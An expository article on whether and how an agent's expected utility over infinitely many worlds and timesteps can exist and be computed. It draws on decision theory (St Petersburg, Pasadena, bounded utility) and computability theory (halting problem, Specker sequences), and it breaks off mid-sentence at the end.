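# Computing Expected Utility over an Infinite Future

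## The calculation, and what it means to compute it

Expected utility is decision theory's standard measure of how good an action is when the agent is uncertain of its outcome. For each available action, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a utility (a number for how good it would be) and a probability, multiplies the two, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest total. With two actions and three outcomes, the calculation can be done by hand.

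If an agent cares about every moment of an endless future and cannot rule out any of infinitely many hypotheses about its surroundings, its expected utility is a sum with infinitely many terms. That sum may have no value, a value that no procedure can find, or a value that a short program can approximate to any desired accuracy. Telling these cases apart takes some decision theory and some computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do.

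### The sum and its three sets

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the sum, over outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the act. The usual reason for caring about this number is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. As *A Computable von Neumann Morgenstern Representation Theorem* states it, an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy three axioms exactly when the expected value of some utility function ranks the gambles in the same order as the agent does. One axiom requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble not change their ranking. Another excludes gambles that are infinitely better or worse than others, so the theorem does not apply to an agent that attaches infinite value to some prospect.

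For an agent that acts in time, an outcome is a whole history. Take a possible world $w$ to be one complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to the agent's actions, with probability $p(w)$. Number the timesteps 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let $r(a,w,t)$ be the reward that action $a$ yields in world $w$ at step $t$ (the average reward, if chance plays a part inside the world). Then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} p(w) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} r(a,w,t).$$

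The probability does not depend on $a$, because a world already includes a response to every action. An "action" can be a single move or a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible history.

The sets of worlds, timesteps and actions may each be infinite. In most of what follows, all three are countable, which means their members can be listed as first, second, third and so on, whether or not the list ends. Worlds with positive probability can always be listed this way, because at most two can have probability 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on.

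Infinite time, infinitely many worlds and infinitely many actions cause different problems. With infinite time, the total utility within a single world may have no finite value. A reward of 1 at every step gives running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, while rewards that alternate between 1 and −1 give totals that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. With infinitely many worlds, the average across worlds may have no finite value even if every world ends after one step. If world $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and utility $2^n$, each world adds exactly 1 to the average, so the sum is infinite. Having infinitely many actions doesn't change the expected utility of any one action, because each is computed separately, but the search for the best action may never finish, and there may be no best action. For example, if action $k$ is worth $1 - 1/k$, the next action is always better.

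Papers differ in how many of these infinities they allow. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) allows all three, with actions and perceptions drawn from the natural numbers and hypotheses that include every computable function. It proves that the expected utility of every policy is then undefined if the utility function is unbounded. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some prior probability to every environment in a very large class and maximizes expected reward over all of them. The paper keeps the worlds and timesteps infinite, but assumes finitely many actions and percepts, rewards between 0 and 1, and weights on future rewards that have a finite sum.

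### The claim that the sets must be finite

De Blanc's papers, including an earlier one from 2007, set off an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Most of it concerned the 2007 proof and the counterexamples that a user named PhilGoetz tried to build against it, with a shorter dispute over whether discounting the future solves the problem. In the comments on his post *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, PhilGoetz also raised a more basic objection. He argued that the utility function must have finitely many possible inputs, not just countably many, because the agent must work out the sum again for every possible action. Both the worlds and the actions had to be finite in number, or else "the agent will take an infinite amount of time to make a decision". He allowed one exception, which he thought unlikely, that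 somebody might solve the utility function analytically, as algebra gives 1 for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... without adding the terms.

One commenter answered that the usual theory of computation has no such requirement. A computable function may accept infinitely many different inputs, as ordinary addition does. If a single input is an endless sequence of perceptions, a program for the utility function only needs to read a finite part of it. The commenter granted that de Blanc's model allows a decision process that no program could carry out. Another reply was that numerical methods exist for estimating integrals.

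PhilGoetz conceded the point, writing that he had disliked the idea of an uncomputable decision process, but that an approximation would be enough if there was something to approximate, and de Blanc's question was whether there was. PhilGoetz's follow-up post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, treats whether the expected value exists as the first question, to be settled before how to compute or approximate it.

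He was right to concede, but the objection deserves a fuller answer than it got. It rests on a confusion between adding up infinitely many terms, which nobody can finish, and finding their sum, which is often easy. The part about actions is stronger. Estimating one action's value may take finite time, but an agent that needs a separate estimate for each of infinitely many actions will never finish.

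### Computing a number

Alan Turing's 1936 definition of a computable number makes "finding out what they add up to" precise. In the paper that introduced the Turing machine (an idealized computer with unlimited memory), he called a number computable if such a machine can print its decimal digits one after another. A machine that prints π never finishes, but π is still computable because the machine prints each digit after finitely many steps.

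An equivalent definition uses errors instead of digits. A number $x$ is computable if a single program, given any error bound $\varepsilon > 0$, halts and outputs a rational number within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The same program must work for every error bound, since for any one bound there is trivially some program that prints a close enough fraction.

Now take infinitely many worlds, numbered $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, where world $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and pays something between 0 and 1. After the first $N$ worlds the remaining probability is $2^{-N}$, so everything not yet added comes to at least 0 and at most $2^{-N}$. For $N = 7$ that is 1/128, or about 0.0078. Seven worlds therefore fix the answer within 0.01, whatever happens in the rest. If the odd-numbered worlds pay 1 and the even-numbered worlds pay 0, for instance, the first seven give

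$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \tfrac{1}{32} + \tfrac{1}{128} = 0.6640625,$$

and the true total is 2/3, about 0.0026 more. Twenty worlds bring the error below one in a million, and every further halving of the error costs one more world.

So a calculation over infinitely many worlds need not take infinite work. But the example depends on a tail bound, which is a computable upper limit on the total contribution of the terms not yet added; here it is $2^{-N}$. Less obviously, it also requires that a program can compute the payoff in each world.

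### Payoffs that no program can find

Suppose the worlds and probabilities stay the same but the payoffs change. Given a list of all computer programs, world $n$ now pays 1 if the $n$th program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. The payoffs still lie between 0 and 1, and the tail after $N$ worlds is still at most $2^{-N}$, so the total, $K$, exists. But no program computes $K$, because no program can solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Turing's 1936 work contains the essential argument that the halting problem is unsolvable.

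The proof starts by supposing that there is a program $H$ that takes the text of any program together with any input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "halts" or "loops". A second program, $D$, could then take the text of any program $P$, run $H$ on $P$ with $P$'s own text as the input, and do the opposite of $H$'s output. It would enter an endless loop after "halts" and stop at once after "loops". If $D$ halts when run on its own text, $H$ must have output "loops", and if $D$ loops, $H$ must have output "halts". $H$ is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. The result also holds for programs that take no input, like those on the list, because an input can be written into a program's text.

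However, we can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, even though we can't in general confirm that a program will never halt. This lets us approach $K$ from below. We run the first program for one step, then the first two for another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that a program that never halts doesn't prevent the others from running. Whenever program $n$ halts, we add $2^{-n}$ to a running total, which rises towards $K$ and never exceeds it. A number is lower semicomputable if some program can approach it from below in this way, even if there is no general way to know how far the total still has to rise.

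If we did know how much was missing, we could solve the halting problem. Suppose a program could compute $K$ to within any given error. To find out whether program $n$ halts, we set $\varepsilon = 2^{-(n+2)}$ and compute a value $q$ within $\varepsilon$ of $K$. We then let the running total grow until it exceeds $q - 2\varepsilon$, which it eventually will because $K$ is greater than $q - 2\varepsilon$. Less than $3\varepsilon$ of $K$ is then missing, which is less than $2^{-n}$. If program $n$ has not halted by then, it never will, because halting would add $2^{-n}$ to the total.

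When the agent compares two actions, it may have a weaker kind of access to the answer. Let action $a$ pay in world $n$ if the $n$th program on one list halts, and let action $b$ pay according to a different list. The advantage of $a$ over $b$ is the difference between two numbers like $K$. An estimate of it goes up when a program on the first list halts and down when one on the second list does, so at any moment it may be too high or too low. A program's successive estimates still converge to the answer, but there is no way to know when they are close. A number that can be approximated in this way is called limit computable. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any point for a preliminary answer. They hold that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit computable, since an ideal that cannot be approximated could not guide practical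 research. Someone who wants only a definition of the right action could reject this requirement, because it assumes that an ideal should guide research.

The trick behind $D$ also shows that a program cannot always list a countable set of worlds. In de Blanc's 2007 paper, the worlds are the functions from natural numbers to natural numbers that fit the observations so far and that some program computes, halting on every input. They are countable because programs are finite texts, and all finite texts can be put in order. In the thread under *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, PhilGoetz inferred that a program could also enumerate these functions, and a commenter proved that none can. Suppose a program did print programs for all of these functions, $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$, and no others. Define $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ (the full proof does this only for inputs that the agent has not yet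 observed). A program can compute $g$, so $g$ must be on the list, yet it differs from every $f_n$ at the input $n$. The terms of a sum over exactly these worlds can therefore be put in order, but no program can list them.

### Levels of difficulty

Some of the questions ahead are harder than the halting problem. Logicians grade such questions with the arithmetical hierarchy, which counts blocks of quantifiers, the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Each claim consists of quantifiers followed by a relation that a program can always check, such as "program $n$ has stopped by step $t$". Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form one block. Quantifiers with a fixed limit, such as "for some $t$ below 100", do not count, because a program can try every case. A claim with $k$ blocks is $\Sigma_k$ if it begins with "there exists" and $\Pi_k$ if it begins with "for all"; a claim that can be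 written in both forms is $\Delta_k$. The hierarchy also classifies a real number $x$ by how hard it is to tell whether $x$ is greater than a given fraction $q$. In Leike and Hutter's definitions, $x$ is computable if that question is $\Delta_1$, lower semicomputable if it is $\Sigma_1$, and limit computable if it is $\Delta_2$. Beyond $\Delta_2$, an ordinary machine cannot even approach the answer, and one needs some form of halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about halting.

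| Level | Form | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_1$ | there exists | Program $n$ halts | Confirm the claim if it is true |
| $\Pi_1$ | for all | Program $n$ never halts | Refute the claim if it is false |
| $\Delta_2$ | both $\Sigma_2$ and $\Pi_2$ | Program $n$ halts and program $m$ never does | Make guesses that end on the right answer |
| $\Sigma_2$ | there exists, for all | Program $n$ halts on only finitely many inputs | In general, none of these |
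| $\Pi_2$ | for all, there exists | Program $n$ halts on every input | In general, none of these |

### The order of the questions

Carrying out the calculation raises four questions, and their order matters. The first is whether the total exists, because if it does not, a program has nothing to approximate. The second is whether there is a stopping rule, so that the agent can tell when it has added enough. The third is whether the agent can rank its actions. Good approximations do not guarantee this, because if two actions have exactly equal value, their estimates stay compatible at every accuracy, and the agent may never discover the tie, however long it computes. The fourth is whether the answer depends on how the agent weights the future. Many of these sums converge only because someone chose a discount function that gives distant rewards ever smaller weights, and a different function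 can favour a different action.

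## Checking that the expected total exists

The expected utility of an action over an endless future is a double sum, with one term $p(w)\,r(a,w,t)$ for each world and timestep. We can check whether this sum has a definite value by adding up the absolute values of its terms. If that total is finite, the original sum is absolutely convergent, so adding its terms in any order gives the same finite value.

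If the sizes of the terms have a finite total, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, some finite batch of terms accounts for all but less than $\varepsilon$ of it. Every order of adding eventually includes that whole batch, and after that the remaining terms can't move the running total by more than $\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, two orders can't settle on different values.

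We may also want to add the terms in infinite groups, summing over all the timesteps of each world first, or over all the worlds at each timestep first. Both groupings give the same total if no term is negative (Tonelli's theorem), though that total may be infinite. They also give the same finite total if the terms' absolute values have a finite sum, even when some terms are negative (Fubini's theorem). So we can first add the absolute values using whichever grouping is easier, and if their sum is finite, we can use either grouping for the original terms.

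*Decision theory without finite standard expected value* (Vallentyne and Lauwers, 2014) gives the general condition. A countable set of numbers has a sum that doesn't depend on order exactly when the positive terms, the negative terms, or both have a finite total. For example, the positive terms 1, 1/4, 1/16, ... add up to 4/3 and the negative terms −1/2, −1/8, −1/32, ... add up to −2/3, so together they add up to 2/3 in any order. If only the positive terms have an infinite total, the sum is positive infinity in any order.

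Bernhard Riemann proved that if the positive terms and the negative terms both have infinite totals, and the terms shrink towards zero, we can reach any total by choosing the order in which we add them. To reach 10, we add positive terms until the running total passes 10, then negative terms until it falls below 10, and repeat. Because both totals are infinite, we can always cross 10 again, and the overshoots shrink along with the terms, so the running total converges to 10.

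A sum can pass this test and still be impossible to compute, like the number $K$ in the previous section. But simple assumptions are enough to pass it. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, and the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then the absolute values of the discounted rewards in any one world add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The average of these totals over worlds is therefore also at most $1/(1-\gamma)$.

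### A total that depends on the order

Suppose world $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ has probability $2^{-n}$. In world $n$, the agent gains $2^n$ at step $n$ and loses $2^n$ at step $n+1$. Multiplying by the probability turns each gain into +1 and each loss into −1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | ... | Total for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | ... | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | ... | 0 |
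| World 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | ... | 0 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| Total for the step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ... | |

Adding world by world gives 0 + 0 + 0 + ... = 0, but adding timestep by timestep gives 1 + 0 + 0 + ... = 1. This example fails the test because the sizes in each row add up to 2 and there are infinitely many rows, so the total of the sizes is infinite.

In each world, the agent receives an amount and loses it one step later, so it ends up with nothing. But at any step $T \geq 1$, there is one world, with probability $2^{-T}$, in which the agent holds $2^T$. It holds nothing in the others, so its expected balance is exactly 1 at every step. An agent that plans up to some final step therefore gets the answer 1, however far away that step is.

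The formula for expected utility in the previous section adds up each world's rewards before averaging over worlds, so by that definition the answer is 0. This makes sense if utility belongs to whole histories. Someone who thinks that each moment's expected reward matters in its own right has just as much reason to average over worlds at each timestep before adding, and we can't tell from the numbers which order is wrong.

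With discounting, both orders of summation give $\gamma$. World $n$ contributes $\gamma^n - \gamma^{n+1}$, and when we add these differences over all the worlds, everything cancels except the first $\gamma$. If we add by timesteps instead, step 1 contributes $\gamma$ and every later step contributes $\gamma^t - \gamma^t = 0$. The absolute values of the terms have the finite sum $\gamma(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$.

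However, as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches 1, not 0. Very slight discounting therefore gives nearly the timestep-by-timestep answer, although the undiscounted total is 0 in every world. Using a discount factor very near 1 to make the sum well-behaved can thus change the answer.

Discounting also has to be strong enough. If we replace the payoffs of $2^n$ with $4^n$, the gain in world $n$ is $2^n$ after weighting by probability. With discounting, the gain contributes $(2\gamma)^n$ and the loss has size $\gamma(2\gamma)^n$. The sizes of the gains and losses have a finite total only if $\gamma$ is below 1/2. At $\gamma = 0.4$, both orders give 2.4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, both give positive infinity, but this answer is no more reliable than the earlier ones, because we can drive the running total to negative infinity by adding enough of the losses before each gain.

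### The St Petersburg gamble with and without a delay

The St Petersburg gamble is the classic form of the previous section's example, in which worlds each add 1 to an infinite average. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays out $2^n$ if that takes $n$ tosses, which has probability $2^{-n}$.

First suppose that the prize $2^n$ arrives at step $n$. The discounted expectation is then

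$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Now suppose that every prize arrives at step 1, however many tosses it took. The discounted expectation is $\gamma + \gamma + \gamma + \dots$, which is infinite for any $\gamma$ above 0. Choosing a smaller $\gamma$ doesn't help, because it shrinks all of the prizes by the same factor.

Discounting works in the delayed version only because the larger prizes come later. It can't control payoffs that grow across possible worlds rather than over time. For that, we need to limit the payoffs or have probabilities that shrink faster than the payoffs grow. If the bank behind the gamble can pay at most $2^{20}$, about a million, the first 20 possibilities contribute 1 each and all the others together contribute 1 more, so the expectation is 21 even without discounting. De Blanc's theorem shows that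 an agent that gives positive probability to every computable world can't rely on its probabilities to shrink fast enough, so it needs a limit on utility.

### The Pasadena game

The St Petersburg gamble at least has a definite expectation, though an infinite one. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced a variant without even that. In their Pasadena game, someone again tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes $n$ tosses, the player wins $2^n/n$ when $n$ is odd and loses $2^n/n$ when $n$ is even. After weighting by probability, the terms are

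$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 - \dots$$

In this order they add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. But the positive terms and the negative terms each have an infinite total, so Riemann's theorem applies. Vallentyne and Lauwers note that taking two positive terms for each negative one, as in $1 + \frac13 - \frac12 + \frac15 + \frac17 - \frac14 + \dots$, gives a total one and a half times as large, about 1.04.

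We can't fix this by adding up the payoffs within each world first, because each world contains only one. Nover and Hájek reject the idea that any order is privileged, even the seemingly natural order of the tosses. Reordering the rows of the payoff table doesn't change the game, so it shouldn't make the game more attractive.

The exchange paradox, also called the two-envelope paradox, has a similar source. Suppose that for $n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, two envelopes contain $2^n$ and $2^{n+1}$ dollars with probability $\frac13(\frac23)^n$, and that you receive one of them at random. If yours contains 1 dollar, swapping is sure to gain you a dollar. If it contains any larger amount $x$, the other envelope contains $2x$ with probability 2/5 and $x/2$ with probability 3/5, so swapping gains you $x/10$ on average. So it seems you should swap without looking. But whoever holds the other envelope can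 reason the same way, and you can't both gain. If we instead group the terms by pair of envelopes, the gains and losses cancel. *Exchange paradox* traces the puzzle to a sum of expectations that doesn't converge and so can't support a decision to swap.

These games are artificial, but *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson, 2026) argues that real choices have the same defect if we care about all future lives equally, add up their value and maximize the expected total. It models a civilization that spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each cluster is at least as likely to found a new one as to die out. The average life may be good or bad. The total value is finite in every possible outcome, but very large totals are likely enough that the positive and negative parts of the expectation are both infinite. Wilkinson calls a simplified gamble with this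 property the Aquila game.

The model is speculative, as Wilkinson grants, but the argument works as long as there is a positive probability that something like it is true. An otherwise ordinary prospect that includes even a small chance of such a game has no expectation. Discounting would restore one here if it outpaced the expected growth in the number of clusters, but anyone who holds that a life matters equally whenever it occurs can't accept this.

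### Ranking gambles that have no expectation

An agent may be able to choose between such gambles without assigning each an ordinary expected value. Vallentyne and Lauwers build on two 2008 proposals by the philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Mark Colyvan.

Easwaran's proposal uses the average payoff over many independent plays. A gamble has the weak expectation $v$ if, for any positive error, the probability that the average over $n$ plays falls within that error of $v$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows. When a gamble has a finite ordinary expectation, the weak expectation is the same number. A theorem gives two conditions for a finite weak expectation to exist. First, $x$ times the probability of a payoff larger than $x$ in size must approach zero as $x$ grows. Second, the expectation calculated with all payoffs larger than $x$ in size replaced by zero must converge as $x$ grows.

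The Pasadena game meets both conditions. The chance of needing more than $n$ tosses is $2^{-n}$, and multiplying it by the payoff size $2^n/n$ gives $1/n$, which shrinks to zero. The limited expectations are the partial sums of $1 - \frac12 + \frac13 - \dots$, which converge to the natural logarithm of 2, so this is the weak expectation. Someone who plays many times will very probably end up behind if each game costs slightly more than this, and ahead if it costs slightly less.

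This is a reason to prefer one order of adding only if the results of many plays are a good guide to the value of one. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of the value of a single play. An agent that chooses once how to influence the whole future is making a single play.

Some gambles have no weak expectation either. For example, we can change the signs in the Pasadena game so that the limited expectations keep swinging between 0 and 1 and never converge. Vallentyne and Lauwers then assign the gamble the interval from 0 to 1. But if a player is equally likely to win or lose each St Petersburg prize, the interval runs from negative infinity to positive infinity, so it doesn't narrow down the gamble's value. Weak expectations also can't distinguish between two gambles when both have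 infinite ones.

Colyvan's proposal handles many of these last cases by comparing gambles state by state. Suppose a St Petersburg gamble pays 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and another gamble on the same coin tosses pays 1.8, 5, 9, 17 and so on. Both have infinite expectations, but the second pays 0.2 less with probability 1/2 and 1 more otherwise. The difference averages 0.4, so the second gamble is better. The method fails if the difference has no expectation. For instance, if we add the Pasadena payoffs to the St Petersburg prizes, the difference between the new gamble and the old one is the Pasadena game. Vallentyne and Lauwers therefore use the weak expectation of the difference, which makes the new gamble better by about 0.69.

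Even the combined method can't compare two St Petersburg gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities in different states. In one state the first gamble pays 4 and the second pays nothing, and in an equally probable state the payoffs are swapped. The same pattern repeats for larger prizes. The differences are 4, −4, 8, −8 and so on, and their average can be made to take any value. Vallentyne and Lauwers accept that neither gamble is better and that they aren't equally good. This is hard to accept if only the probabilities of the outcomes should matter.

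A later version of Colyvan's method avoids that result by matching payoffs by rank, for example comparing median with median and 90th percentile with 90th percentile. It therefore ranks gambles with the same probabilities as equal. But Wilkinson points out that this version can't compare the Aquila game with a sure payoff of zero, so it can't rank actions that change the probability of human extinction. Weak expectations do worse, since the Aquila game doesn't have one.

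He proposes a stronger rule. It cuts off an equal small fraction of probability at the top and bottom of a gamble's range of payoffs, takes the expectation of what remains, and lets the fraction shrink to zero. If the results converge, their limit is the gamble's invariant value. Every gamble whose probabilities are symmetric around some number has that number as its value, so the Aquila game is worth 0. The same method, applied to the differences between payoffs of equal rank, ranks all of Wilkinson's test cases, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about mixing gambles. If a long future is more likely to be good than bad, the method also ranks any increase in the probability of that future above any finite benefit today. Wilkinson suspects that every risk-neutral rule able to rank these choices has that consequence.

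The standard axioms don't settle which of these rules is right. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite values for the Pasadena and St Petersburg games are consistent with these axioms. One could even value Pasadena more highly, although St Petersburg pays at least as much after every sequence of tosses. Their earlier paper, *Perplexing expectations*, suggests adding axioms to settle the matter.

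### An argument from stronger axioms

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, strengthen the axioms and conclude that preferences that lead to the St Petersburg paradox are themselves defective. Their example is Lin, who values every extra dollar equally and ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by their expectations. She also prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

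If the St Petersburg gamble paid nothing after the $n$th toss, it would be worth $n$ dollars to her. The full gamble is better than that for every $n$, so she values it above any finite sum of money. But the gamble is sure to pay a finite sum, so she wouldn't trade anything she values above every finite sum for it. Therefore no certain prize, finite or infinite, is worth exactly as much to her as the gamble, even if we measure utility in hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large ones.

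This can cost her money. Suppose that Lin holds ticket A for one St Petersburg gamble, and someone across town offers her 100 dollars and ticket B, for a separate gamble of the same kind, in exchange for A. The trip costs 50 dollars, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has won 16 dollars. Ticket A is still undecided and is worth more to her than 116 dollars, so she keeps it and goes home 50 dollars poorer. She would have done the same whatever finite amount B had won. Foreseeing her reactions wouldn't prevent such losses, because in a slightly different set-up she would pay 50 dollars to avoid learning the result of a gamble.

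Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies whenever the possibilities are divided into a countable list of cases, each with positive probability. If an agent would find one option at least as good as another in every case, she should find it at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better in some case. Lin prefers B given any particular result for ticket A, and prefers A given any particular result for ticket B, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other.

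A similar contradiction follows from a principle about mixtures called Countable Independence. Suppose we replace each component of a countable mixture with something at least as good, and at least one component that has positive probability with something better. The principle requires that the new mixture be better than the original. The St Petersburg gamble is a mixture of its possible prizes, and Lin prefers the gamble to every one of them. If we replace each prize with a copy of the gamble, the result must be better than the gamble. But a mixture of copies of the gamble is the same gamble, so the gamble would have to be better than itself.

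Decision theorists commonly accept both principles for finite lists of cases. The main issue is whether the reasons for accepting them also apply to infinite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that they do, because the finite version also protects an agent from choosing a sure loss after learning something new, and questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary.

Bounded utility is enough to satisfy both principles. If every outcome's utility lies between $-B$ and $B$ for some number $B$, every gamble's expectation does too, so no St Petersburg gamble can arise. But Russell and Isaacs don't require a bounded scale of real numbers. Given the ordinary finite axiom for mixtures, their principle is equivalent to a condition they call Limitedness, which forbids any infinite sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some fixed starting point.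 This allows some goods to be infinitely better than others. An agent may give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but she may not give each later day absolute priority over the one before, because the importance of the days would then grow without end.

### The case for unbounded utility

Bounded utility also has strange consequences. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that if utility has an upper limit, there must be some future date such that we should trade a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. They note that this assumes the bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the future will be. Someone whose utility levels off as total happiness grows can avoid this conclusion, because more happiness later also reduces the utility the bar adds.

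A second example, which Russell and Isaacs take from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, is harder to avoid. Methuselah says that, for any probability above zero, he would prefer that chance of enough extra years of life to a certain dollar. If his utility had an upper limit, a small enough chance of even the best possible life would be worth less to him than the dollar. Russell and Isaacs agree that his preferences seem fine, but such preferences also allow a St Petersburg gamble over years of life, which raises all of Lin's problems. They say they aren't sure what to think.

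Defenders of unbounded utility can keep the finite principles and give up the countable ones. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) slightly modifies the classical axioms to accommodate unbounded utility and proves that the resulting theory is consistent. He doesn't start from rules like Colyvan's, because he thinks they may be true but aren't basic enough to serve as axioms. A consistency proof, however, doesn't explain why Lin should be content with her losses. For similar cases, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne answer that each of the agent's choices is rational when she makes it, and that she loses only because she can't control her later choices. Russell and Isaacs point out that this answer would also undermine the same argument for the finite principles.

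Unbounded utility also commits an agent to accepting extreme gambles. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell defines fanaticism as the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, having some larger finite good with that probability is better than having the original good for sure. According to Goodsell, an agent with unbounded utility should sacrifice their own life for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently important outcome.

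## Finding out when to stop adding

To compute the total to within 0.01, an agent must know when the remaining terms can no longer change it by more than 0.01. Absolute convergence guarantees that such a point exists but doesn't provide a way to identify it.

If no term in a sum is negative and the running total never passes some fixed number, the running total converges, by the monotone convergence theorem. But there may still be no program that can find the limit, even if a short program can print all the terms.

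### Specker's sequence

Specker (1949), in *Nicht konstruktiv beweisbare Sätze der Analysis* (roughly, "theorems of analysis that have no constructive proof"), gave the first example. He built a sequence of fractions that never decreases, stays below 2, and can be printed by a simple program. No single program can work out, for every error bound, how many terms it takes for the sequence to come that close to its limit.

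The construction starts from a numbered list of searches. Search $k$ goes through 0, 1, 2 and so on, looking for a number with some property that a program can check. We choose the list so that no program can tell, for every $k$, whether search $k$ ever succeeds. The halting problem gives such a list, where search $k$ looks for a step by which the $k$th program has stopped. At stage $n$, we run searches 0 to $n$, each up to the number $n$, and add up $2^{-k}$ for every search $k$ that has succeeded.

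No program can compute the limit, for the same reason that none can compute $K$ in the first section. If we knew how much of the sum was still missing, we would know when each search could no longer succeed.

Any computable, rising, bounded sequence of fractions with no computable limit is now called a *Specker sequence*. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Specker sequence* draws the lesson that a theorem can guarantee the existence of a very complicated object even when the starting data are very simple. Constructive mathematicians accept a proof of existence only if it provides a method of finding the object, so they need more than a bound to prove that a limit exists. Berger and Bridges note in *Rearranging Series Constructively* that, for a series of non-negative terms, such a proof must also show that the partial sums get arbitrarily close to one another and stay close. Without that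 requirement, the theorem that every bounded rising sequence has a limit would be as strong as the claim that every real number either is zero or has a size greater than zero, which constructive mathematicians cannot prove.

To know when to stop adding, the agent needs a computable tail bound. The running total is a lower estimate of the true total, and adding the bound to it gives an upper estimate. Specker shows that a computable sequence of intervals, each inside the last, always has a computable number in common. If the lengths of the intervals shrink to zero, the agent can find that number by going through them in order and stopping when one is short enough.

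### A payoff on halting

In the first section's example, world $n$ has probability $2^{-n}$ and pays 1 if program $n$ halts and nothing if it doesn't. Now suppose that the payoff arrives at the step when the program halts.

Without discounting, the expected total is still $K$, and its binary digits give another proof that no program computes it. The $n$th binary place is worth $2^{-n}$, so the $n$th digit of $K$ is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. For example, if programs 1, 3 and 4 halt and programs 2 and 5 run forever, $K$ begins 0.10110. A program that computed these digits would solve the halting problem for every program on the list.

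Infinitely many programs halt and infinitely many don't, so $K$ has only one binary expansion. nLab's *Specker sequence* gives essentially this sum as an example of a limit that no program can compute.

If we discount the rewards with $\gamma = 0.99$, a program $n$ that halts at step $t$ contributes $2^{-n} \times 0.99^t$ to the expected total. To find the total to within 0.01, we run programs 1 to 8 for 528 steps each and add the contributions of those that halt. The omitted worlds have a total probability of $2^{-8}$, about 0.0039, so they can't add more than that. Any of the eight programs that halts later gives a reward of less than 0.005 after discounting, because $0.99^{528}$ is about 0.00496. Even if all eight halted later, the total error would be below 0.009, so we don't need to know whether the programs still running will halt.

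Suppose that program 1 halts at step 10, program 3 at step 200 and program 6 at step 5, and that the other five are still running after 528 steps. We can then compare what we know about the two totals:

| | Added so far | Most that could still come | The total lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted at 0.99 | 0.4838 | 0.0057 | 0.4838 and 0.4895 |
| Undiscounted | 0.6406 | 0.3594 | 0.6406 and 1 |

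Running the same programs for longer immediately narrows the discounted range, but the undiscounted range doesn't change until another program halts. Program 2 alone accounts for a quarter of a unit of uncertainty, which may never be resolved if the program never halts.

The agent's utility is bounded in both cases, so a bound on utility isn't enough. The bound limits how much the worlds that the agent hasn't yet looked at can contribute, but not how late a payoff can arrive in the worlds it has looked at. Without discounting, a payoff after a trillion steps counts as much as one after ten. Discounting adds a tail bound over time to the tail bound over worlds that the probabilities already provided, but it does this by changing the quantity we compute. In this example, the discounted total is less than 0.49, while $K$ is more than 0.64.

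### Letting the discount factor approach 1

We might try to recover the undiscounted total by computing discounted totals with $\gamma$ closer and closer to 1. Each of these is computable, but bringing the value of later halts below 0.005 takes 528 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$, 5,296 at 0.999 and 52,981 at 0.9999.

Write $K_\gamma$ for the discounted total. As $\gamma$ rises towards 1, $K_\gamma$ rises towards $K$. In the previous section's table of gains and losses, the discounted totals approached the wrong value, but that can't happen here because no reward is negative. To see how large the gap is, take the first $N$ programs, and let $T$ be the latest step at which any of them halts (ignoring those that never do). Discounting takes at most $(1-\gamma)T$ from a payoff that arrives by step $T$, so

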